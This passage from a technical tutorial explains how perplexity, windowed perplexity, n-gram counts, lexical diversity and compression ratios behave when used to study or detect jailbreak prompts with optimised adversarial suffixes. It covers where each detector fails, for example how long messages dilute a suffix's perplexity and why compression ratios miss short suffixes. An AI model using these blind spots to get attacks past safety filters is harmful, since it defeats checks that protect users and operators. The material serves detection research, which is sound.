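The post also used the averaging rule to explain a published result. Alon and Kamfonas had plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales for requests with an optimised suffix. The points formed a straight, sloping band, with lower perplexity for longer messages. The post first repeated their calculation, and its scores for the human-written jailbreaks differed from theirs by about 0.2%. It then generated artificial data points without any text. For each point, it used the averaging rule to combine a request of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and a suffix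 of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000, with some random variation. The artificial points are hard to tell apart from the real ones in the chart.

In the post, this match was judged by eye, and the settings may have been tuned to the data. The explanation is still convincing because it uses few settings and simple arithmetic. The sloping band appears whenever a stretch of very improbable text with a nearly fixed length follows plain text of varying length, so it does not require any special connection between the length of an attack and how unusual its wording is.

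The rule predicts a curve that looks straight only over a short range. With the post's settings, lengthening a message from 40 to 80 tokens lowers its perplexity from about 2,400 to about 150, but going from 400 to 800 tokens lowers it only from 17 to 13. This fits the post's observation that longer prompts followed a different slope in a second collection, which had prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with an optimised suffix became hard to distinguish from prompts with a harmless row of exclamation marks instead.

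### Windowed perplexity

Researchers can limit this averaging by computing perplexity over short stretches of text and reporting the highest value. Jain and colleagues divided each prompt into consecutive windows of 10 tokens. The table shows the results for windows of different lengths on the 335-token message above, assuming that the question comes first, then the machine output, then the remaining text, and that surprisal is uniform within each part.

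| Length of window | Highest perplexity in any window |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10,000 |
| 20 tokens | 2,100 |
| 40 tokens | 520 |
| Whole message | 30 |

The machine output is 20 tokens long, but 20-token windows do not recover its full perplexity because the output begins at token 16 and the windows begin at tokens 1 and 21. Overlapping windows that advance one token at a time would avoid this misalignment.

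However, shorter windows are more likely to give harmless prompts high scores, because an average over a few tokens fluctuates more than an average over many, and the method takes the highest average. With a window of one token, the harmless question about soil scores 2,000 because of the word "aerate".

Windowed perplexity also tends to rise with message length, since a longer message has more windows. If one window in 1,000 of ordinary text exceeds some value by chance, a message with 30 windows has about a 3% chance of containing at least one such window, and a message with 300 windows has about a 26% chance. A study that compares long jailbreaks with short ordinary messages can therefore find a difference in windowed perplexity even if both consist of the same kind of text.

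No single window length is best for every scoring model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested lengths of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens with six models. They used each model to separate machine-generated attack suffixes, many of them fluent, from ordinary prompts chosen to have similar whole-text perplexities. The best length was one token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for the last. It differed even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Windows of 20 tokens always did worse, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute to the ordinary text that such windows include around the suffix.

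Keeping a running total avoids the need to choose a window. For each token, the program adds the amount by which the token's score exceeds a baseline, or subtracts the shortfall, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A single rare word raises the total briefly, while a long run of moderately unusual tokens keeps raising it. On the smaller Llama 2 model, a running total of surprisal had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for windows of one token. These figures come from a deliberately difficult test in which whole-text perplexity could do no better than guessing, so they show how the methods compare but not how accurate they would be on everyday traffic.

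### Subtracting entropy from surprisal

A token can have a high surprisal because many continuations were plausible. After "My favourite word is", almost any word will be improbable, but none will be very strange. Entropy measures this uncertainty as the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A program can calculate it before looking at the actual token.

The LessWrong post proposes subtracting entropy from surprisal to obtain what it calls "surprise-surprise":

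S₂ = (surprisal − entropy) / log(size of the vocabulary)

Suppose four tokens could come next, each with a probability of 0.25. The entropy and the surprisal of whichever token appears are both 2 bits, so S₂ is zero. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, but the surprisal of an improbable token is 6.64 bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the logarithm of which is 15.6 bits. Dividing the difference of 6.40 bits by 15.6 gives an S₂ of 0.41.

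The LessWrong post found typical values of about −0.2 for request tokens and 0.5 for suffix tokens in attacks with optimised suffixes. The measure might also reduce false alarms on unfamiliar languages. A model trained on little Hungarian should spread its probabilities widely on Hungarian text, which raises the entropy along with the surprisal. However, a misspelling in an otherwise predictable sentence would still score high.

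But the post did not test S₂ as a detector, and its advantage over plain surprisal is uncertain. The charts show similar entropy in the requests and the suffixes, so subtracting it does little to widen the gap between them. Any improvement would have to come mostly from smaller variation within each part.

Subtracting entropy could even make fluent attacks harder to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropy often rises when an optimised suffix begins and stays higher, and they use this rise to detect the suffix. Subtraction would remove some of that signal. In their test on Llama 2, a running total of entropy had an AUC of 0.88, slightly below the 0.92 for surprisal, so both quantities tended to rise with the suffix.

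### Why some ordinary text scores high

Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of a large and varied collection of ordinary prompts and found that some scored ten times as high as optimised suffix attacks. Single words and short phrases tended to score highest, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or non-English words.

Very short messages have high perplexity because the first few tokens have little or no context. In the worked example, the perplexity is 1,000 after "Name" and falls to 32 by the fourth token, although the sentence is ordinary. A message that contains only "Photosynthesis" ends before its perplexity can fall. Alon and Kamfonas observed that many of the ordinary prompts with extremely high perplexities were very short, whereas an attack with a suffix is necessarily fairly long, so they combined perplexity with length in their detector.

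Code contains both very predictable and very unpredictable tokens. A closing bracket is often nearly certain, but variable and file names invented by the programmer are hard to predict, as are the memory addresses and identification numbers that fill error logs. The perplexity of code also depends heavily on how much code the scoring model saw in training. Common boilerplate may even score lower than prose.

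The numbers in a math question are often arbitrary. Someone who asks for 4,817 times 392 could just as well have asked about two other numbers, so even an ideal model could not predict the digits. Formulas also use symbols that are rare in the web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

A misspelling usually has no token of its own. The tokenizer breaks it into fragments, and the model may assign a low probability to several of them in a row. One typing error can therefore add more surprisal than a rare but correctly spelled word. If the model doesn't recognise the misspelled word, the error also affects the probabilities of later words that depend on it.

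Text in languages other than English scores high mainly because the model trained on less of it. Switching languages within a message also raises perplexity at each switch, because the model was assigning most of its probability to words in the previous language. NVIDIA warns that its perplexity filter is only for English and will flag many more harmless messages if they contain other languages or code.

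These effects can easily be larger than any difference between attackers and other users. If the ordinary messages in a study are mostly short questions and the jailbreaks are long English role-plays, the jailbreaks may well have lower perplexity. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing messages of similar length in the same language and reporting results for messages with code separately.

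### Counting pairs of tokens

Before neural networks, language models commonly relied on counts of short sequences, known as n-grams. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, returned to this method to compare jailbreaks on equal terms. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams, in a collection of one trillion tokens. The probability of a token then depends only on the one before it:

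p(soil | aerate) = count of "aerate soil" / count of "aerate"

If "aerate" occurs 10,000 times in the collection and "soil" follows it 500 times, the probability of "soil" after "aerate" is 0.05. A pair that never occurs would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so one such pair would make the perplexity of the whole text infinite. Smoothing prevents this by reserving a little probability for unseen pairs. The simplest form adds one to the count of every possible pair. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a word that never follows "aerate" gets a probability of 1 / (10,000 + 32,000), or about 0.00002.

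Boreiko and colleagues use the resulting perplexity to check whether a jailbreak is likely to occur in ordinary text. They claim several advantages for the method. A prompt's score does not depend on the model being attacked, so it stays the same when companies release new models. The method needs only counting, with no neural network to train or run. The score is also easy to interpret, because a researcher can look up which pairs made it high and where they occur. They found that effective attacks relied on rare pairs, some absent from real text and others typical of particular sources, such as Reddit or collections of code.

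Pair counts are also less affected by famous jailbreaks in the training data. A table of pairs cannot store a whole passage, so its scores for old and new prompts are more comparable than a neural scorer's.

The scores depend on the collection of text and on a tokenizer, though not on a language model. Harmless messages in languages or on topics that are scarce in the collection will contain many rare pairs and score high.

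The method's main limitation is that it ignores everything except the previous token. "I want to be the first time in the end of the day after all of the same way to go" is nonsense, but it gets a low perplexity because every neighbouring pair of words in it is common. Text that repeats an unusual name gets too high a perplexity. A neural model can raise the name's probability after a few mentions, whereas a table of pairs assigns it the same low probability every time.

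Shuffling a text's sentences barely changes its pair counts, because only the pairs at sentence boundaries are affected. But it can noticeably change the perplexity computed by a neural scorer. La Cava and Tagarelli use the size of that change to distinguish machine-written text from human writing.

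## Computing lexical diversity

Measuring how varied a text's vocabulary is takes no language model, only a count of words. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR):

TTR = V / N

The type-token ratio is V/N, where V is the number of different words and N is the total number of words. Linguists call the different words "types" and all their occurrences "tokens". Tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that a language model reads.

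The message "Write a poem about a cat. The cat is old, the cat is grey, and the cat likes to sleep in the sun." has 23 words. "Cat" and "the" occur four times each, "a" and "is" twice each, and 11 other words once each. That makes 15 different words, so the ratio of different words to total words is 15/23, or 0.65.

### What counts as a word

This result counts "The" and "the" as the same word. A program that keeps capitals separate finds 16 different words, a ratio of 0.70. If it merges capitals but counts full stops and commas as words, it finds 17 different items among 27, a ratio of 0.63. A program that splits the text only at spaces will treat "cat." and "cat" as different words.

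Researchers also have to decide whether "sleep", "sleeps" and "slept" are one word or three. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2024) lists three options: counting each spelling separately, merging forms that share a dictionary entry, or merging whole word families, which would also group "sleepy" with "sleep". Merging forms lowers the ratio, especially in languages with many word endings.

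Chat messages often include pasted material, which can affect the ratio more than the user's own words do. Shopping lists and tables raise the ratio because a list repeats few words and every number in a table may count as a new word. Code usually lowers it because the same names and keywords recur. An unreadable suffix raises it by adding strings that occur only once. A cipher that swaps each letter for another leaves the ratio unchanged because the same words still repeat, although perplexity will be far higher. Researchers can remove code and tables before counting or report those messages separately, as long as they treat attacks and ordinary messages alike.

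### Why the ratio falls with length

Common words such as "the" soon come round again, so the longer a text gets, the fewer of its words are new. Heaps' law describes this growth of vocabulary approximately:

V = a × N^b

The values of a and b vary from text to text, but b is below 1. The table uses a = 2 and b = 0.8 as an illustration.

| Words in the text | Different words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
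| 50 | 46 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 139 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 289 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 502 | 0.50 |

Dividing the formula by N gives a ratio of a × N^(b−1). With b = 0.8, each doubling of the length lowers the ratio by about 13%. The formula does not apply to texts shorter than 32 words, where it would give more distinct words than total words.

Because the type-token ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, changes in length can create a false trend or hide a real one. *Do Anything Now* found that jailbreak prompts grew longer from month to month, which would lower their ratio even if attackers' vocabulary stayed the same. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024) studied about 300 million comments posted over 34 years. Comments became shorter on most platforms, which should have raised the ratio, but it stayed fairly stable. Yule's K,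 which depends less on length, indicated a decline in diversity. Creo and colleagues also computed the type-token ratio, among other scores, for more than 2 million conversations.

### Measures that correct for length

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window, usually of 50 words, through the text one word at a time and averages the ratios of all the windows. The cat message is too short for a 50-word window, but a 10-word window fits in 14 positions. These windows contain between 6 and 9 different words, and the average ratio is 0.73.

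Words near the ends of a text fall into fewer windows. "Write" is in one of the 14, while "old" is in 10. In *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen (2025) recommends the measure for tracking changes within a fairly long text, but questions its use as a score for the whole text because of this uneven weighting. The weighting matters for jailbreak prompts because an optimised suffix sits at the end of the message and so has less influence on the average.

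HD-D asks how many different words a random sample from the text would contain on average. The sample size n is usually 42 words. A word that occurs r times in a text of N words has this chance of appearing in the sample at least once:

p = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n words from N. Adding up the chances for all the different words gives the expected number of different words in the sample, and dividing that by n gives HD-D. In a sample of 10 words from the cat message, a word that occurs once in the message has a 0.43 chance of appearing, a word that occurs twice 0.69, and a word that occurs four times 0.92. The sum over all the different words is 8.0, so HD-D is 0.80. This is higher than the moving average of 0.73 because the repetitions are close together in the middle of the message, so a single window can contain several of them, whereas a random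 sample draws from the whole text.

Yule's K uses the number of times each word occurs:

K = 10,000 × (Σ r² × Vᵣ − N) / N²

Vᵣ is the number of different words that occur exactly r times. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) gives the formula in this form. For the cat message, the sum is 11 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 16, or 51, and K is 10,000 × (51 − 23) / 23², or about 529. K divided by 10,000 is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same, which is about 5% here. A higher K therefore means less diversity, the opposite of the other measures.

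The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) reverses the procedure by fixing the ratio, usually at 0.72, and measuring how many words it takes on average for the text to fall to that level. The calculation for the cat message is as follows.

1. The program starts at the first word, adds one word at a time and recalculates the ratio. After 12 words, 8 of them different, the ratio is 0.67. This is the first value below 0.72, so the segment ends there and a new one begins.
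2. The remaining 11 words include 10 different ones, a ratio of 0.91, so they do not complete a segment. They count as a fraction of one: (1 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.32. The forward pass therefore has 1.32 segments, with an average length of 23 / 1.32, or 17.4 words.
3. The program repeats the procedure from the last word backwards. The first segment now takes 16 words, and the other 7 words count as 0.51 of a segment. The average length is 23 / 1.51, or 15.2 words.
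4. MTLD is the average of the two passes, 16.3 words.

### How well the corrections work

In *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), McCarthy and Jarvis compared MTLD with the type-token ratio, HD-D, Yule's K and other measures, and concluded that MTLD was the only one that did not vary with text length. Later studies disagree about which measures are unaffected by length, and Bestgen attributes the disagreement partly to how researchers test them.

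The usual test for whether a measure depends on text length cuts a text into halves, thirds or quarters and checks whether the pieces score the same on average as the whole. But if an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction, the whole essay contains that repetition and the two halves do not. A measure sensitive to the repetition will score the halves as more diverse, and the test will wrongly attribute the difference to length. Bestgen's alternative splits each group of four consecutive words at random among four samples, one word to each. Each sample has a quarter of the words but still spans the whole text.

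Bestgen analysed three collections of essays and monologues by learners of English. Measures that reduce every text to the same length, such as HD-D, produced scores that did not depend on the original text length. However, the scores from all of these measures were sensitive to the reduced length that the researcher chose.

Suppose a prompt repeats an instruction of 20 different words many times. With a moving window of 20 words, its ratio is 1.00, because any 20 consecutive words are all different. With a window of 50 words, its ratio is 0.40. An ordinary paragraph might score 0.90 with the shorter window and 0.80 with the longer one, making it less diverse than the repetitive prompt in the first case and twice as diverse in the second. A researcher comparing two groups of prompts should therefore use at least two window lengths and be suspicious of a difference that appears with only one.

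### Messages under 100 words

Most of these measures come from research on essays and speech samples, and many chat messages are much shorter.

| Measure | Under 50 words | 50 to 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Only between messages of equal length | Only between messages of equal length |
| Moving average | Only with a shorter window | Usable with a window of 50 |
| HD-D | Only with a smaller sample | Usable with a sample of 42 |
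| Yule's K | Too unstable | Only as an average over many messages |
| MTLD | Unsuitable | Unreliable |

MTLD is the least suitable measure for short messages because it may be calculated from only one or two segments. Changing "the cat is grey" to "her coat is grey" in the cat message would raise its type-token ratio by 13%, from 0.65 to 0.74, but its MTLD by 46%, from 16.3 to 23.8. If no word repeats, as in "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the number of segments is zero and MTLD is undefined.

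*Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of speech by 20 learners of English in which MTLD depended less on length than the type-token ratio did when samples had at least 100 words. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, uses the same minimum. *SlopBench* (2026), which compares writing by language models with human writing, scored texts as short as 20 words. The models had a higher MTLD than people in every type of text, but the gap was widest where the human texts were shortest, and *SlopBench* warns that some of the gap may come from length.

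Yule's K is also unstable in short texts. Replacing a word that occurs once with a repeat of another word that occurs once raises K by 20,000 / N², where N is the number of words in the text. The increase is 50 points in a 20-word message and half a point in a 200-word message.

For messages of 20 to 50 words, the best available option is HD-D with a sample size of perhaps 20 words, kept the same for attacks and ordinary messages. Messages shorter than 20 words contain little to measure. Di Marco and colleagues combined each user's comments into one text, but the most common type-token ratio was still 1 because many users had written only a few words. Leaving out the shortest messages is reasonable, but it may remove far more ordinary messages than jailbreaks, so a study needs to report how many it dropped from each group.

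### Two studies with opposite results

*An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) found that jailbreak prompts had a more diverse vocabulary than ordinary messages. It describes an earlier workshop paper, *Prompter Says* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2024), as finding the opposite.

Hussain and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, draft prompts designed to draw false medical claims from a chatbot. The prompts concerned COVID-19, the viral disease mpox, and colloidal silver, an unproven remedy. The researchers tested the drafts in batches of ten and sent failures back for revision until they had more than 100 that worked. They then sampled 32 prompts on each topic, 96 in total, and compared them with 96 messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. To find these messages, they searched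 WildChat for keywords on the same topics and filtered out toxic messages.

| Average per message | Jailbreak prompts | WildChat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Dale-Chall readability score | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Length | 938 | 2,556 |
| Punctuation marks | 10 | 87 |

The difference in type-token ratio is far larger than chance would produce in 96 independent prompts per group (p = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸). But the 96 attacks are not independent, because one model wrote them all on three topics, using failed drafts to guide later ones. The p-value is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks by other authors.

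### Whether length explains the reversal

Hussain and colleagues do not give the unit of length, but it must be characters. The example prompts they print have fewer than 100 words each, so the attacks cannot have averaged 938 words. At about six characters per word, including the space, the attacks averaged roughly 160 words and the WildChat messages 430.

Under Heaps' law with b = 0.8, text with a ratio of 0.64 at 2,556 characters would have a ratio of 0.64 × (2,556 / 938)^0.2, or 0.78, at 938 characters. The attacks scored 0.81, so length would explain 0.14 of the 0.17 difference. With b = 0.77, it would explain nearly all of it.

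Length could also explain Lee and colleagues' result, since Hussain and colleagues report that the jailbreaks in that earlier study were longer than the ordinary prompts. In both studies, the group with the longer texts had the lower type-token ratio, as we would expect if jailbreaks and ordinary messages drew on equally varied vocabularies. *Do Anything Now* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It found that jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as regular prompts, and with b = 0.8, that difference alone would make their ratio about 8% lower.

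The results for the separate topics suggest that length is not the full explanation. The WildChat messages about mpox averaged only 1,311 characters, close to the 940 of the mpox attacks, so length should raise the ratio from 0.64 to no more than 0.68. Yet Hussain and colleagues report that the ratios for each topic were close to the overall averages, which leaves most of the mpox gap unexplained. The calculation from the overall averages probably overestimates the effect of length, since a few very long messages can raise the average length a great deal while hardly changing the average ratio.

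Length therefore explains the direction of both results and probably much of the gap in the second, but something else also separated the health prompts from the WildChat messages. Recomputing lexical diversity for both groups with HD-D, or on only the first 100 words of each message, would show how much of the gap remains.

### Other possible causes

Punctuation is one possible explanation for the gap. The WildChat messages had about 34 marks per 1,000 characters and the attacks 11, which suggests that many of the ordinary messages contained lists or pasted documents. If the software counted punctuation marks as words, the ratio for WildChat would be too low. Suppose the ratio without punctuation was 0.75 in both groups. Adding 87 marks of six kinds to a 430-word message lowers it to 0.64, while adding 10 marks of three kinds to a 160-word attack lowers it only to 0.72. Punctuation could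 therefore produce about half of the reported gap.

The choice of ordinary messages may also matter. A keyword search favours long messages because they are more likely to contain a given keyword, even if they mention the topic only in passing. Typical phrases in the WildChat sample included "music preferences" and "supply chains", which are unlikely subjects for a health question.

Another difference is that a language model wrote all the attacks, while people presumably wrote or pasted most of the WildChat messages. Studies disagree on whether models use a more varied vocabulary than people. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found that all but two of the studies it covered reported lower diversity in model-written text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found a higher type-token ratio for model-written text in every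 collection it tested.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the higher diversity that *SlopBench* found in model-written text. *SlopBench* describes email as its closest comparison because the human and model texts were similar in length, and the models' emails still had an MTLD of 107.3 to 149.8, compared with 101.5 for people's. However, these models are much newer than GPT-3.5, so the vocabulary of the health prompts may not follow the same pattern.

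Hussain and colleagues suggest that the attacks may use more academic language to sound credible. The type-token ratio is weak evidence for this, because a list of nursery words can score as high as a list of medical terms. Their readability result is slight evidence against it, since the attacks scored a little lower, and so easier to read, on the Dale-Chall measure, which rises with sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and was one of several comparisons, so it may well be due to chance.

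They also list high vocabulary diversity as a strong signal for filtering out such prompts. On the illustrative Heaps curve, any text shorter than about 90 words has a type-token ratio above 0.81, the average for the attacks. A filter that flagged high ratios would therefore block many short, harmless questions.

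## Computing compression ratios

The compression ratio of a text is its compressed size divided by its original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition. Unlike the type-token ratio, which ignores word order, the compression ratio also reflects repeated phrases, sentences and blocks of text.

### How LZW compresses a phrase

LZW, named after Lempel, Ziv and Welch, replaces strings of characters with numbered codes from a dictionary. The dictionary starts with only single characters, numbered 0 to 255. At each step, the program finds the longest entry that matches the next part of the text and writes down its code. It then adds the matched string plus the character after it to the dictionary. The table shows these steps for "no no no no no", with underscores for spaces.

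| Step | Matched string | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | no (256) |
| 2 | o | o_ (257) |
| 3 | _ | _n (258) |
| 4 | no | no_ (259) |
| 5 | _n | _no (260) |
| 6 | o_ | o_n (261) |
| 7 | no_ | no_n (262) |
| 8 | no | none |

The phrase has 14 characters of 8 bits each, or 112 bits. The 8 codes need 9 bits each because the numbers go beyond 255. They take up 72 bits in total, so the ratio is 72/112, or 0.64. The decoder can rebuild the dictionary from the codes, so the file does not have to contain it.

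"photosynthesis" also has 14 characters, but no pair of neighbouring letters occurs twice. LZW writes 14 codes, or 126 bits, so the compressed version is longer than the word, with a ratio of 1.13.

### What gzip and zlib add

Both gzip and zlib use a method called DEFLATE, which has two stages. The first searches the preceding text for a match of at least three characters and replaces the repeat with an instruction to go back a certain distance and copy a certain number of characters. For "no no no no no", it can write the first three characters and then an instruction to go back 3 and copy 11. Usually, gzip looks back no further than 32 kilobytes (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*), which is roughly 5,000 words of English.

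The second stage, Huffman coding, gives common symbols such as "e" shorter codes than rare ones such as "q", which saves space even where no string repeats.

Ratios from different programs are not comparable. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, gzip reduced the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, to 38% of its size, while the older UNIX program compress, which uses LZW, reduced it to 43%.

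### Which way the ratio points

Researchers define the compression ratio differently, so a higher value can mean either more or less compression. Amadori, Cirulli and colleagues divide the compressed size by the original size in *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025). Di Marco and colleagues report the share of bytes saved in their study of social media comments. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size. The table shows the three results for a text that shrinks from 1,000 bytes to 400.

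| Definition | Result | With more repetition | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed / original | 0.4 | Falls | Amadori and colleagues |
| 1 − compressed / original | 0.6 | Rises | Di Marco and colleagues |
| Original / compressed | 2.5 | Rises | *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* |

The term "compression ratio" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023) also uses it for the share of bytes saved. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes its score as compressed size over original size, but its formula divides original size by compressed size.

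Creo and colleagues report that LZW scores fell as texts got longer, and take this to mean that the longer texts were not more redundant. But they also state that higher scores mean greater complexity. If so, the lower scores indicate that the longer texts were more redundant. Scoring one sentence pasted fifty times would show whether redundant text scores high or low.

Converting a published average can introduce an error. Two texts with ratios of 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.45. Under the third definition they score 3.33 and 1.67, which average 2.5, and 2.5 converts back to 0.40.

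### Why short messages barely compress

A compressed file contains some bytes besides the compressed text, such as a header that identifies the format and a checksum for detecting errors. gzip adds at least 18 of these bytes and zlib adds 6. gzip turns the 14 bytes of "photosynthesis" into 34. If the compressed text were always 60% of the original size, gzip's extra bytes would raise the ratio to 0.96 for a message of 50 bytes, 0.69 for 200 bytes and 0.61 for 2,000 bytes.

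The other reason is that the program starts with an empty dictionary, or in gzip's case with no earlier text to copy from, so it has to write out every word in full the first time. The table shows how well LZW compresses "no no no…" as the text gets longer, with no header included.

| Characters | Codes | Compressed bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 72 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 16 | 144 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 23 | 207 | 0.26 |
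| 1,000 | 76 | 684 | 0.09 |

The text is equally repetitive throughout, but its ratio falls by a factor of seven. The effect is smaller for ordinary prose but still large. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 32% of its size, whereas Delétang and colleagues got 48% when they compressed Wikipedia text in short chunks.

Longer texts also contain more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared news summaries averaging 52 words, article openings averaging 76 words and full articles averaging 452 words. Their compression ratios, converted to compressed size over original size, were 0.44, 0.42 and 0.38. Headers and empty dictionaries cannot explain the difference, because each ratio comes from 500 texts joined into one. More likely, each article repeats the same names and phrases, while 32 kilobytes of summaries cover about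 a hundred different stories.

Length can therefore produce a false trend, as it can with the type-token ratio. Di Marco and colleagues found, using gzip, that social media comments became less repetitive over the years, but most comments also became shorter, which has the same effect on the score. Their analysis accounts for the number of different words in each comment, which only partly corrects for length.

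### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to compare texts of equal length. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru et al., 2026) limited its main comparison of human and model-written texts to documents of 466 to 489 words. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest also works, but adding shorter texts later means recomputing all the scores. Cutting a jailbreak prompt to its first 500 characters may also remove the part that makes it unusual, such as a suffix or a block of padding. Sampling passages from several places in the prompt reduces that risk.

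The chosen text length can affect the result. Hadad and colleagues also computed the ratio for the first sentence of each document, then for the first two, and so on. Beyond roughly 20 sentences, the ratio levelled off for human writing but kept falling for model-written text. Using only short extracts would have hidden most of this difference.

Another correction is to subtract the fixed overhead. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents leave each other written notes, subtracts 24 bytes from each compressed size so that short notes do not score too high. This corrects for the header but not for the empty dictionary.

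Priming the compressor with ordinary text deals with both. The researcher compresses a fixed collection of ordinary text B, then compresses B followed by the message x, and takes the difference:

cost of x = C(Bx) − C(B)

Here C is the compressed size. The header is in both terms, so it cancels out. B already contains common words and phrases, so the compressor can refer back to them even when the message is short. With gzip, B and the message together must fit into the 32-kilobyte window. Zstandard, a newer program, can instead build a reusable dictionary from sample texts.

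Burden and colleagues suggest compressors such as LZW and gzip as an alternative to a language model for estimating conversational complexity. Their definition considers each message in the context of the conversation so far, so B would be the earlier turns.

A primed score depends on the choice of B. It measures both repetition within the message and how much the message resembles B, which makes it more like perplexity.

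Joining many messages into one file, as Amadori and colleagues did with each user's tweets, also makes the header negligible, but the resulting ratio mostly reflects repetition between messages. A hundred jailbreaks from the same template would have a very low joint ratio even if none of them repeated a phrase internally.

### What the ratio detects and misses

Compression is good at finding copied blocks. Suppose a message consists of the same 500-byte passage pasted twice, and the first copy compresses to 300 bytes. The second copy adds only a few bytes, so the ratio falls from 0.60 to about 0.31. Recurring template phrases and padding also lower the ratio. For example, zlib reduces a row of 1,000 exclamation marks to fewer than 20 bytes.

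Because the program also exploits repeated phrases, the ratio may not match lexical diversity. Hadad and colleagues found that texts by GPT models had a comparatively varied vocabulary but still compressed more than human writing. Documents they built from randomly drawn words compressed much less than either.

The ratio does not reflect meaning. The compressor treats an instruction repeated in different words as new text. A rare word takes about as many bits to encode as a common word of the same length if neither has appeared before, because an unprimed compressor has no data on word frequency. A cipher that swaps each letter for another leaves both the LZW ratio and the type-token ratio unchanged.

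The ratio depends partly on the kind of text and its writing system. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) found that code compresses more than natural language, so a pasted program usually lowers a message's ratio. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, each Russian letter takes two bytes, and the first is nearly always one of the same two values, so Russian text tends to have a lower ratio than English text with the same content.

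### Why random characters score as complex

Random text scores near the top of the scale, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity. It has few repeats and no character is more common than the others, so the compressor has to record nearly every character in full. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, LZW also gives a high score to the digits of pi, because it finds no pattern in them. *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017), which gives this example, recommends trying several compressors and taking the lowest result.

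Random text can have a ratio well below 1. Specifying one of 26 lower-case letters takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, while the original text uses 8 bits per letter. The ratio of a long string of random lower-case letters can therefore fall to about 0.59. With all 95 printable keyboard characters, the limit is 0.82.

The ratio for ordinary prose is not far below the first figure. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports an average gzip ratio of 0.54 for human-written texts and 0.59 for machine-written ones. With a compression ratio alone, one could thus easily confuse random letters with prose.

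The ratio is even less suitable for finding an optimised suffix in a long message. Suppose a 2,000-character message with a ratio of 0.50 gains a suffix of 120 characters that compresses as badly as random keyboard characters. The overall ratio rises to about 0.52. The human-written texts in Creanga and Dinu's sample had a standard deviation of 0.03, so ordinary variation would hide the change. Computing the ratio over short windows doesn't help as it does with perplexity, because any short text barely compresses.

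### Compression programs and language models

A language model can also serve as a compressor, since the summed surprisal of a text is close to its compressed length. Unlike gzip, it starts with knowledge of the language, which helps most with short texts. Gzip turns the 29 characters of "Name two ways to aerate soil." into 49 bytes. With the illustrative probabilities from the worked example for perplexity, the summed surprisal is only 33 bits, or about 4 bytes. For longer texts, *AlphaZip* (2024) tested a compressor based on GPT-2 on 10,000-character samples of literature and speeches. It reduced them to 29% of their size on average, compared with 45% for gzip.

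The two methods can also rank texts in opposite orders. Creanga and Dinu's machine-written texts were more predictable than the human ones (GPT-2 perplexity of 30 against 40) but less repetitive, as shown by their higher gzip ratio. Hadad and colleagues instead found that gzip compressed model-written text more than human writing. Their result is more convincing because they controlled for length. Creanga and Dinu report no such control, and the machine-written texts in their wider dataset contained about a fifth fewer verbs, which suggests that they were shorter. The studies also used different models, so length may not fully explain the disagreement.

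For jailbreak research, a language model is better for assessing short messages and unusual wording, while a general-purpose compressor is better for measuring repetition in long messages. The compressor is also useful for comparing prompts from different years, because it has no training data that might include famous jailbreaks. It uses almost no computing power, and anyone can reproduce the result with the same program and settings.

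### Classifying prompts by compression

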